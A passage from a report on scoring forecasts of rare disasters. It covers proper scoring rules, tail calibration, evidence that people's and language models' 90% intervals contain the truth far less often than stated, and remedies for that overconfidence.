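Serafini and colleagues found much the same for forecasts that are closer together. They compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 over 10,000 cells of a map, and expressed a preference only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. When 1 in 1,000 was true, the log score favoured it 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. When 1 in 3,000 was true, each score favoured it 15% of the time. In nearly all the other cases there was no preference. Their calculation needs no observations, so the organiser of a forecasting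 contest can run it beforehand to check whether the contest could tell its entrants apart.

If no event has occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the probability p of an event in each trial is about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3.0. One event raises the limit to 4.7/n. Serafini and colleagues use a two-sided interval, whose upper end would be 3.7/n with no events.

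By this rule, the 1,000 system-years without a disaster that cut Wide's mean give a limit of 3 in 1,000 a year. That is three times the top of Wide's interval, so most of the reassurance came from combining the record with what Wide already believed. Getting the limit below 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone would take 30,000 comparable system-years without a disaster. It is easier to test a chatbot that many times, but tests that are variations on one attack are not independent, so they count as fewer trials.

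### One event can decide a ranking

When Narrow and Wide are asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given system will cause a disaster next year, each should report their mean, which is 2.7 in 100,000 for Narrow and 46 in 100,000 for Wide. On the log score, Narrow gains 0.00043 points on Wide for every system-year without a disaster. When a disaster happens, Narrow loses 2.8 points more than Wide, which cancels the lead from about 6,500 system-years without one. On the Brier score, a disaster cancels the lead from about 4,100 such system-years.

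After 1,000 system-years without an event, Narrow's lead amounts to odds of only 1.5 to 1. That is weak evidence for the ranking, so the scores aren't defective if the ranking is later overturned. If scorers published those odds next to the ranking, readers could see how weak the evidence was.

The likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as the log score, favours the higher forecast over a forecast of 0 only once the event has happened. With a true probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 trials will contain no event, and the forecast of 0 then gets the better log score as well. Jewson overlooks this problem when recommending the likelihood, and writes that it favours the higher forecast in every sample.

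A prize for first place makes things worse because, as MacKay points out, a reward that jumps at some threshold is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Forecasters who are behind will exaggerate in the hope of a lucky win, and the leader may copy the rivals. When MacKay was leading a World Cup forecasting tournament in the mathematics department at York, he switched to more cautious probabilities for the last few games to protect his lead. In a contest over 1,000 rare events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, an entrant who says 0 throughout has a 37% chance of beating every other forecast, which is a very good gamble for someone who only wants to win.

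Making a score depend on rivals' forecasts creates a further problem, because it can reward forecasters for misstating the probability. Earthquake researchers have used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which forecasters bet against one another and the winners take the losers' stakes. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more players. If the others' forecasts are too high on average, a player can gain by forecasting below the true probability. Ranking forecasts by how each does against a fixed reference is also biased. With 10,000 map cells and a reference five times too high, this method almost never ranked the true forecast above one that was three times too low, and it ranked the low one higher a third of the time.

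### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were acquitted on appeal. Serafini and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for their example because it is comparable to the probability that one model gave for a strong earthquake nearby in the days before. One earthquake can't show whether the model's probability was too low.

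In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show what goes wrong when people judge forecasts only on extreme outcomes. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster knew the centre each time, the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution, and the "extremist" knew the centre but always added 2.5 to it. That is a large shift, since only one outcome in 20 exceeded 1.64. Lower scores are better in every column.

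| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, highest 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist ranks last over all cases but first over the highest 5%. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as disasters usually are.

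If yes-or-no forecasts are scored only when a disaster happens, the log score is always −ln q, where q is the forecast probability, so the best forecast is 100% every time. Giving disasters extra weight also distorts forecasts, but less severely. If an event counts w times as much as a non-event, the best report for a forecaster who believes the probability is p is wp/(wp + 1 − p). With w = 100, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 should report 9%. Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by checking every occasion on which someone gave a probability above 1%, but not by the outcome.

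For quantities such as deaths or damage, there is a proper way to emphasize extremes. The CRPS, the score for whole distributions from the previous section, is a sum of Brier scores for the questions "Will the outcome be below x?", taken over every x. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives more weight to some values of x:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

A scorer interested in incidents with more than 50 deaths could set w(x) to 1 above 50 and 0 below. All incidents still count, including those with no deaths, so a forecaster who keeps predicting high death tolls gets a worse score. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a weight on values above 1.64 restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575. Forecasters should not choose the weights themselves.

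Weighting a score reflects what the user cares about, but it adds no evidence. Neyman and Pearson proved that the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions is based on their likelihood ratio, and therefore on the unweighted log score. When Lerch and colleagues tested this on forecasts that differed in the tails, the unweighted log score often detected the better forecast more reliably than the weighted scores did. The theorem applies when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, which is rarely true in practice.

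Recording how large each outcome was can provide more evidence. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, trained models to predict strong wind and heavy rain in south-eastern France. Some models learned only whether the weather had passed a threshold, while others learned from the measured wind speeds and rainfall amounts. The models trained on measurements had an advantage that grew as passing the threshold became rarer. The study is about building forecasts, but its reasoning also applies to scoring them, because a yes-or-no record counts both a near miss and a calm day as "no". For events with no near misses to measure, forecasters need substitute questions.

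### What no score can see in the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper score, a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have almost the same expected penalty as the true distribution.

The proof is short. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a much heavier tail. Mix them into a forecast M, which gives F a small weight λ and G the rest. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecast A when outcomes come from B. If outcomes came from M, then M would be the best forecast, so S(M, M) is at most S(G, M). Outcomes from M come from F with probability λ and from G otherwise, so the inequality becomes

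λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G) ≤ λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).

Because the score is proper, S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Replacing it and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F)).

If the scores on the right-hand side are finite, that side shrinks to zero as λ does. But the far tail of M is as heavy as the tail of F, however small λ is.

Suppose the true distribution of yearly deaths from some technology excludes human extinction, and a forecaster adds a 1 in a million chance that all 8 billion people die. That raises the forecast's expected deaths by 8,000 a year, but it worsens the forecaster's log score by only a millionth of a point a year, too little for anyone ever to notice.

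Brehmer and Strokorb also show that for some questions about tails, such as "What is the highest death toll that could happen?", no scoring rule makes the honest answer the uniquely best one. The highest possible toll under a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two maximums, so it jumps as soon as the distribution with the higher maximum gets any weight, whereas expected scores change gradually.

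In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) consider the result less damaging than it sounds. They argue that the same problem arises outside the tails, since mixing in a tiny amount of another distribution can give a distribution any variance while hardly changing its expected score. If the number of observations times λ is small, no method can use the data to tell the two distributions apart. They still see value in scores for practical tasks such as predicting the highest rainfall of the year. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that users often want a high quantile or an average over the tail, which are easier to score than the far tail.

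This is a fair defence of scoring rainfall forecasts, where each year brings a new maximum. It gives little support for scoring extinction forecasts, where the dispute is about a part of the distribution that has produced no data.

### Checking the tail separately

When the data include some extreme outcomes, scorers can check the tail directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks for outcomes above a high threshold t.

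First, the scorer checks how often outcomes exceed t by adding up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding t and comparing the total with the number of times it happened. The ratio of the two should be close to 1. Second, the scorer checks how far outcomes exceed t. For each outcome above t, the scorer finds its quantile in the part of the forecast above t, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. These quantiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, the forecast tails are too light.

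A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. A forecaster who gives every outcome above t half its true probability gets the sizes right but expects half as many disasters as occur. Another may get the average number of disasters right but badly underestimate the large ones.

Allen, Koh and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical methods for correcting the forecasts. The method with lighter tails had an average CRPS only about 1% better than the other's, and the checks showed that its tails were much too light. The other method, which used a curve designed for extremes, did far better on both checks, although formal tests still found faults at some thresholds. They also prove that Brehmer and Strokorb's result still holds when several scores are used at once.

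Tail calibration can't replace a score, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution can pass the calibration check without knowing anything about the case at hand. Checking it also requires extreme outcomes. Only about one reading in 200 exceeded the highest rain threshold, 15 millimetres, but the dataset was large enough that this still left roughly 400 readings.

The first check also works for yes-or-no forecasts, even when they concern different events. If the events are independent and their small forecast probabilities add up to 3, the chance that none of them happens is about 5%, which is the 3/n rule again. A forecaster who gave a thousand independent risks a probability of 1 in 100 each, and saw none of them happen, was almost certainly too pessimistic. If the forecasts had been 1 in 100,000 each, seeing no events would be the expected result and almost no evidence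 that the forecasts were too high.

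## How often people's 90% intervals contain the truth

People's 90% intervals often miss the truth, and the interval score penalizes those misses. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews earlier experiments in which 90% intervals typically contained the true value between 30% and 60% of the time. *Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy) puts the figure below 50%.

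Overconfidence on this scale can change a risk estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster's knowledge justifies Wide's interval, 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, but the forecaster gives Narrow's, 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Intervals this much too narrow would contain the truth 59% of the time, near the top of the range that McKenzie and colleagues give, yet Wide's mean is 17 times Narrow's.

When intervals are too narrow, the errors compound in a risk model. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) raised this problem about a large American study of nuclear power safety, which used bell curves on the log scale with 5% and 95% limits at each level of the analysis. Suppose a model multiplies five independent factors, and the analyst gets every median right and gives each factor a 90% interval spanning one order of magnitude. If these intervals contain the truth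 only 50% of the time because the true bell curves are wider, the model's mean is too low by a factor of about 430.

### Experiments on general knowledge

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1969) describes asking Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis for several quantiles of ten unknown quantities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that among students who gave 1% and 99% quantiles, 46% of the true values fell outside the range, instead of the intended 2%. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside, 200 times the intended share. When students gave "astonishingly" low and high values, 38% of the true values fell outside.

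Ignorance of the subject doesn't fully explain such results. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown in which 31 people were given extensive historical data for each of 14 quantities they had to estimate, such as the future level of the consumer price index. Their 98% intervals still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, copying the lowest and highest historical values would have avoided every miss.

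The wording of the question also affects how often intervals contain the truth. Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) used questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People's 80% intervals contained the answer 39% of the time when they gave a single range, and 57% of the time when they gave the two ends separately, each with a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond it. Soll and Klayman found that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow contains the truth 39% of the time.

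People who give a 90% interval may not be 90% confident in it. In five experiments reported in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that the width of people's intervals hardly changed with the level of confidence requested. Participants gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain (an example from *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*), then estimated that only about half of their intervals would contain the answer, and even fewer did.

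If people give much the same interval whatever confidence level they are asked for, they should look overconfident at high levels and less so at low ones. Budescu and Du found this pattern in a study summarised in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. Their participants' 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide.

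### What expertise buys

McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology (IT) professionals for 90% intervals on 20 facts about the university and 20 about the IT industry. Each group served as experts on one set of questions and novices on the other. On the half of each set that asked for percentages, experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance.

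The experts did know more, and their intervals on the percentage questions were centred closer to the truth, which raised coverage. But those intervals were also narrower, which lowered coverage, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Coverage alone therefore shows almost no benefit from their expertise, though the interval score would probably favour the experts.

On questions about quantities, the experts' intervals contained the true answer 43% of the time and the novices' 36%. The students did especially badly on the IT questions, where the true answers averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that novices struggle to make their intervals wide enough when the numbers are so large. They did not test this, but it is a worrying possibility for anyone who asks for estimates over many orders of magnitude.

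Another 136 students predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected 48% coverage from novices, which was nearly right, and 75% from experts, which was far too high. Readers of an expert risk assessment may also overestimate how often its intervals contain the truth.

Professionals don't do much better when they forecast quantities that matter to their work. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Önkal and others in which 90% intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time, with no difference between experts and novices. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the American stock market's return over the next year from chief financial officers and other finance executives. Their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. But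 executives who answered in the same quarter were all forecasting the same return, so the study contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts, and the 2008 crash affected several of those tests.

Physicists have also underestimated their errors. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared published values of physical constants with later, more precise ones. In 1941, for example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, with a stated error of 4. The value accepted today is about 16 higher, four times the stated error. The scatter of measurements from different laboratories does not reveal an error they all share.

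*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a test on a new and fast-growing risk. In April 2020, British experts and members of the public were asked for 75% intervals on four outcomes, including deaths and infections in the country by the end of the year. A well-calibrated person would expect three of the four intervals to contain the true value. The average was 1.8 for the 93 experts who answered everything and 0.5 for 1,459 lay people.

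Expertise helped much more here than in the UCSD experiment. The experts' median estimate was 30,000 deaths, compared with an official count of about 75,000. For infections, the median error was a factor of 3.2 among experts and a factor of 26 among lay people. But all four outcomes concerned one pandemic, so someone who misjudged its course could easily miss several. The experts were also volunteers recruited through social media, and the "true" number of infections was an estimate.

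### Why the intervals are too narrow

Yaniv and Foster argue that people trade accuracy for informativeness. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a house that sells for $525,000, after one person estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. Many people would prefer the first estimate even though it is wrong. The 90% interval score also favours it, with a penalty of 140,000 points against 600,000 for the wide interval. The wide interval would score better only if the price were above $548,000 or below $452,000. It is therefore quite reasonable to prefer a narrow interval that just misses to one that is too wide to be useful, but labelling such narrow intervals "90%" is still an error if they miss half the time.

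If people made this trade deliberately, rewarding good calibration should reduce it. Pickhardt and Wallace, in work reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, tried course credit and feedback from a scoring rule, and neither changed the number of misses. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* defends the informativeness theory by arguing that the trade is a mostly unconscious habit, and that small experimental rewards don't justify the effort of overriding it. It compares the habit to the Stroop task, where people asked to name the colour of the ink tend to read out the word instead.

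Juslin, Winman and Hansson have a different explanation. They think people recall a few similar cases and treat the spread of that small sample as if it were the spread of all the possibilities. A simplified version shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone remembers n cases from the same distribution as the true value, and gives the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval. The true value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, and it lies outside the interval only if it comes first or last. Coverage is therefore

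1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With four remembered cases this is 60%. Reaching 90% takes 19 cases, far more than most people can keep in mind at once.

A small sample is much less misleading when someone else has already chosen the interval, because the share of remembered cases that fall inside the interval is correct on average. The memory theory therefore predicts that people can judge the probability of a given interval even if they can't produce a good one. The same group's *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) tested this in two experiments, and overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged intervals instead of producing them.

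That result also fits the informativeness theory, since a person judging an interval has no need to make it informative. A later study by Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2008) distinguishes the two theories better. Overconfidence in producing intervals was correlated with short-term memory capacity and barely fell with extensive practice, whereas practice quickly reduced overconfidence when people judged given intervals. A wish to be informative does not explain the link with memory. But the memory theory doesn't easily explain why Teigen and Jørgensen found similar widths at different confidence levels, because even four remembered cases would let someone give a narrower interval for 50% than for 90%. Both theories are probably partly right.

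The evidence for anchoring is weaker. According to this theory, people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it, so writing down the guess first should make them more overconfident. Block and Harper tested this in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) and found that people who first wrote down their own best guess became less overconfident.

### Groups that come close to the stated level

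Some people give well-calibrated intervals. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, weather forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's highest temperature, and the intervals contained the actual temperature 73% and 79% of the time. Weather forecasters make such forecasts constantly and learn the answer within a day. Even so, participants in another weather-forecasting study, by Staël von Holstein, were badly calibrated.

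Auditors did well when giving intervals for the balances in companies' accounts. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Tomassini and others in which auditors' 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time, while their 50% and 80% intervals tended to be too wide. The auditors had received detailed training and could revise their answers after consulting the experimenters, so their professional knowledge may not fully explain the results.

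More information about the case can also help. In a simulated factory run by Pickhardt and Wallace, students' 98% intervals missed 32% of outcomes three days ahead but 7% one day ahead. The students did not improve over the 17 simulated days. Forecasters of AI catastrophes get no quick feedback and have no nearly finished event to observe, so the weather forecasters are a poor guide to how well calibrated they are likely to be.

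### How little ten questions reveal

These coverage figures come from groups. A test of one expert is much less informative because luck strongly affects short tests. The next table gives the chance of passing two tests with 90% intervals, assuming the questions are independent.

| True coverage | At least 8 of 10 inside | At least 16 of 20 inside |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
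| 60% | 17% | 5% |

On a ten-question test, a calibrated person's 90% intervals contain seven or fewer of the true answers 7% of the time. Someone whose intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time in the long run still gets eight or more 17% of the time. Twenty questions are enough to identify most people with 60% coverage. Telling 90% coverage from 80%, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 130 questions.

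Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, criticise the common practice of only comparing the share of an expert's intervals that contain the truth with the stated confidence level. If passing requires an exact match, adding questions makes the test worse, because a perfectly calibrated expert becomes less likely to pass. With 90% intervals, such an expert has a 39% chance of getting exactly nine out of ten, an 18% chance of exactly 45 out of 50, and a 13% chance of exactly 90 out of 100.

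Some researchers prefer to presume that an expert is badly calibrated until the answers show otherwise, for example that true coverage is within five percentage points of 90%. With 20 questions, no score can meet this standard at the usual 5% significance level. Even with 250, a perfectly calibrated expert would pass only about two-thirds of the time. Most real elicitations use fewer than 20 test questions, enough to identify very badly calibrated experts but too few to certify well-calibrated ones.

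Asking more people the same few questions doesn't solve the problem. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short list may happen to contain many deceptive questions, which would make even a large group look overconfident simply because of the questions chosen.

### Remedies and their measured effects

People judge intervals better than they produce them, so one remedy is to let them choose their own level of confidence. In the four-step format, experts give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this on 79 experts, who estimated disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. Once converted to 80% intervals, the experts' ranges contained the truth 68% of the time on average. That is still below 80%, but much better than the 39% that Soll and Klayman found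 with single ranges, although the people and questions were different.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") builds on this format. Experts answer privately, compare and discuss their answers, and answer privately again before an analyst combines the results. Dharmarathne and colleagues describe its use with 58 people who answered 13 test questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Experts usually state different levels of confidence for different questions, and converting them all to one level adds another source of error.

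For rare risks, that error can be large. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1 in 100,000, and the expert is 60% confident that the true risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The usual conversion to a 90% interval multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. On the ordinary scale, this gives an upper limit of 14.5 in 100,000 and a lower limit below zero. On the log scale, the same rule gives an upper limit of 32 in 100,000. Assuming a bell curve on the log scale instead gives an upper limit of 90 in 100,000. An analyst should therefore choose the conversion before seeing the answers, or ask the expert to confirm the converted limits.

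Asking for each limit separately takes less effort, and it raised coverage from 39% to 57% in Soll and Klayman's comparison. Teigen and Jørgensen also obtained wider intervals this way. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* suggests that people recall more varied evidence when they consider each limit separately. *Health Opportunity Costs* (Soares, Sculpher and Claxton, 2020) used the method with 53 clinicians and policy experts, who named values that they were 90% certain the truth was above or below. Nobody knows the true values, so the study can't show whether the intervals were wide enough. The finance executives in Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's study also gave each limit separately, but their intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time.

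Another approach is to divide the possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each. Haran, who developed a version of this method in a doctoral dissertation, reports that it reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. In an earlier experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, students either gave quantiles or judged the probability that a quantity exceeded each of five stated values. Their 98% intervals contained the true value 66% of the time when they gave quantiles and 95% of the time when they gave probabilities, but 80% of the time when they answered on a log-odds scale.

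Part of this improvement may come from the hint that the stated values give. For a rare risk, bins of equal width on a linear scale would also be useless, because nearly all the probability would fall in the lowest bin. One bin per order of magnitude would work better.

Training with feedback has been studied the longest. Alpert and Raiffa told their students how badly they had done and urged them to set their extreme quantiles further apart. The table shows how often 98% intervals contained the truth before and after training in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review.

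| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups of business students | 61% | 77% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, students from other departments | 79% | 91% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 61% | 88% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 68% | 80% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 54% | 76% |

Every group improved, but none reached 98%. People may simply have widened all their intervals, so a better average interval score would be stronger evidence of learning. Training also doesn't always carry over to new tasks. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that people who had learned to give better probabilities improved modestly on several related tasks but not at all on two others.

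An analyst can also widen the intervals afterwards. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes that people first give reasonable bounds without worrying much about coverage, and then widen them by a factor based on how such intervals usually perform. If 90% intervals have 50% coverage and errors follow a bell curve, the right factor is 2.4. On the log scale, this would widen Narrow's interval from two orders of magnitude to 4.9, making it wider than Wide's. The factor is reliable only to the extent that the test questions resemble the real ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues add that experts who suspect an analyst will adjust their answers may adjust them too, so the analyst should agree on the procedure with them first.

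None of these experiments tested a remedy on very small probabilities or measured its effect in orders of magnitude. The four-step results are the most relevant, because disease rates and animal populations can vary by large factors, but they don't show how the method would perform on a risk that might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. A direct test would randomly assign people to the formats and ask about known frequencies across that range, such as rare causes of death. Scoring the answers with the log interval score would show whether the wider intervals did better despite their extra width.

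## How often language models' 90% intervals contain the truth

Some risk studies now use language models in place of experts, but in most tests the models' intervals, like people's, have been too narrow. In one recent test, the newest models' intervals contained the truth at close to the stated rate, but the questions were very unlike questions about rare risks.

### Forecasts of quantities in the news

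*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. Software generated the questions from news articles, and the answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% interval.

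No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of such a figure is about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling error therefore can't explain the shortfall from 90%, but it could easily explain GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.1 (74.6%).

Some of the questions were too easy for a forecasting test. Two of the three published examples have answers that were public before September 2025: the $300 billion a year in climate finance that rich countries agreed on in November 2024, and the 260 deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025. If many questions are like these, coverage on open questions is lower than the headline figures. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five, probably because the models searched longer on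 harder questions.

Coverage fell as the true values grew. Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was over 100,000, and for several models the figure was below 50%. But this comparison groups questions by their outcome, so even a calibrated forecaster would do somewhat worse on the largest values, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Grouping the questions by the model's median estimate would avoid this problem.

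Several models also had poor log interval scores for quantities between 0 and 1. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that rates and percentages require a different kind of reasoning. That group would include all the rare risks in this report, but it would also include a 40% market share, so the result can't show how well the models would estimate a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The models rank differently by log interval score than by coverage. GPT-5.4 had higher coverage than Claude Opus 4.6 (75.3% against 73.6%) but a worse score (7.32 against 7.00). In a version of the test with background information instead of search, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had coverage of about 73% at high reasoning effort, but Opus scored 6.74 and Sonnet 7.80. Sonnet's intervals must have been wider, its misses larger, or both.

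If these scores use natural logarithms, a score of 7.0 equals 3.0 in orders of magnitude. On that scale, a calibrated forecaster whose intervals always spanned a factor of 100, like Narrow's, would expect a score of 2.5. A factor of 100 would be far too wide for most quantities in the news, so a minority of very large misses probably accounts for most of the models' average scores.

Search helped the weaker open-weight models more than the leading ones. More reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Stating the 90% level in the prompt mattered about as much. When the prompt omitted it, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4.

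### Estimates in powers of ten

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used a scale closer to that of risk estimates. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 estimation questions for calibration and 500 for testing, all from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. For example, the answer to a question about the total weight of the world's ants in pounds is 11, meaning 10¹¹. The models also give both ends of their intervals as whole powers of ten, so the interval score is in orders of magnitude.

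GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59%, and its 99% intervals 64%. Across the models tested, 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people's intervals also hardly widen when a researcher asks for more confidence. The main models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all small and cheap at the time and now old, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

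GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals missed the true answer 37% of the time, and their average interval score was 27.9. If the intervals spanned two to eight orders of magnitude on average, the average miss was between 2.7 and 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 500 to 3,000.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the shortfall. One of the four sample questions is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the key's answer is 10¹³. The state's area is about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny's is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the correct number is about 4 × 10¹⁴. An interval from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would contain it but would count as a miss. Such errors are probably not the main cause, because another way of getting intervals from GPT-4o-mini, described below, reached 90% coverage with the same key.

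### Newer models

The shortfall has narrowed, at least on some questions. But in April 2026, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues) reported that the 95% intervals of 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The 400 questions were about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

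The best evidence on later models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Six models forecast the results of economics experiments from the experiments' plans. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. For each of five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. For GPT-5.1, they contained 65.3%.

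GPT-5.1 was tested on both these economics questions and QuantSightBench. If its errors follow a bell curve, its intervals were about 70% as wide as they should have been in both tests. The economics questions were therefore probably not much easier to give good intervals for than QuantSightBench's, and the newer models' better coverage probably reflects real improvement. The evidence is still limited, since GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions came from only 21 papers and results within a paper are related. Most of the results were also effects of a fraction of a standard deviation, so they provide little evidence about intervals for quantities that might lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

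Calibration has also improved on a different kind of test, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which measures the gap between models' confidence in their answers and their accuracy. The average gap fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Training may bring further gains. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, trained a forecasting system on questions about the next day's news. Its scores on numerical forecasts improved much more clearly than its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The software around a model also affects its scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the relative weighted interval score (lower is better) was 0.87 in the researchers' system and 4.15 in the worst of the others.

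*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested up to 30 models on forecasting series that grew faster and faster and might then collapse, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. At long horizons, the more capable models scored worse, mainly because they set their 90% quantiles too high. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

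The ordinary scale that Merrill and colleagues used to score the forecasts probably exaggerates this result, because it penalises overestimating exponential growth far more than underestimating it. Scores on the log scale might show a smaller reversal or none. An error of nearly seven orders of magnitude is very bad on any scale, though, and losses from AI-enabled crime could easily grow quickly and then stop growing when defences improve.

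### Answering from part of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model answers each question as if from a slice of its own distribution that holds only a share β of the probability. Under this proposal, the model reports the quantiles of that slice as those of the whole distribution.

If the full distribution is well calibrated, an interval at level c then contains the truth with probability c × β. With β = 65%, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. GPT-4o-mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% are close to this, but they would also fit a model that gives almost the same interval whatever level the prompt specifies. Asking for 50% intervals would help distinguish these explanations, because coverage would be about 33% under truncation but about 60% if the intervals stayed the same.

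A more direct test is to ask the same question many times. Suppose the slice starts at a random point between the 0% quantile and the 1 − β quantile of the full distribution. The lower end of a 90% interval lies 5% of the way into the slice. Its position in the full distribution is therefore spread evenly between 0.05β and 0.05β + (1 − β). The 5% quantile of those positions is

0.05β + 0.05(1 − β) = 0.05,

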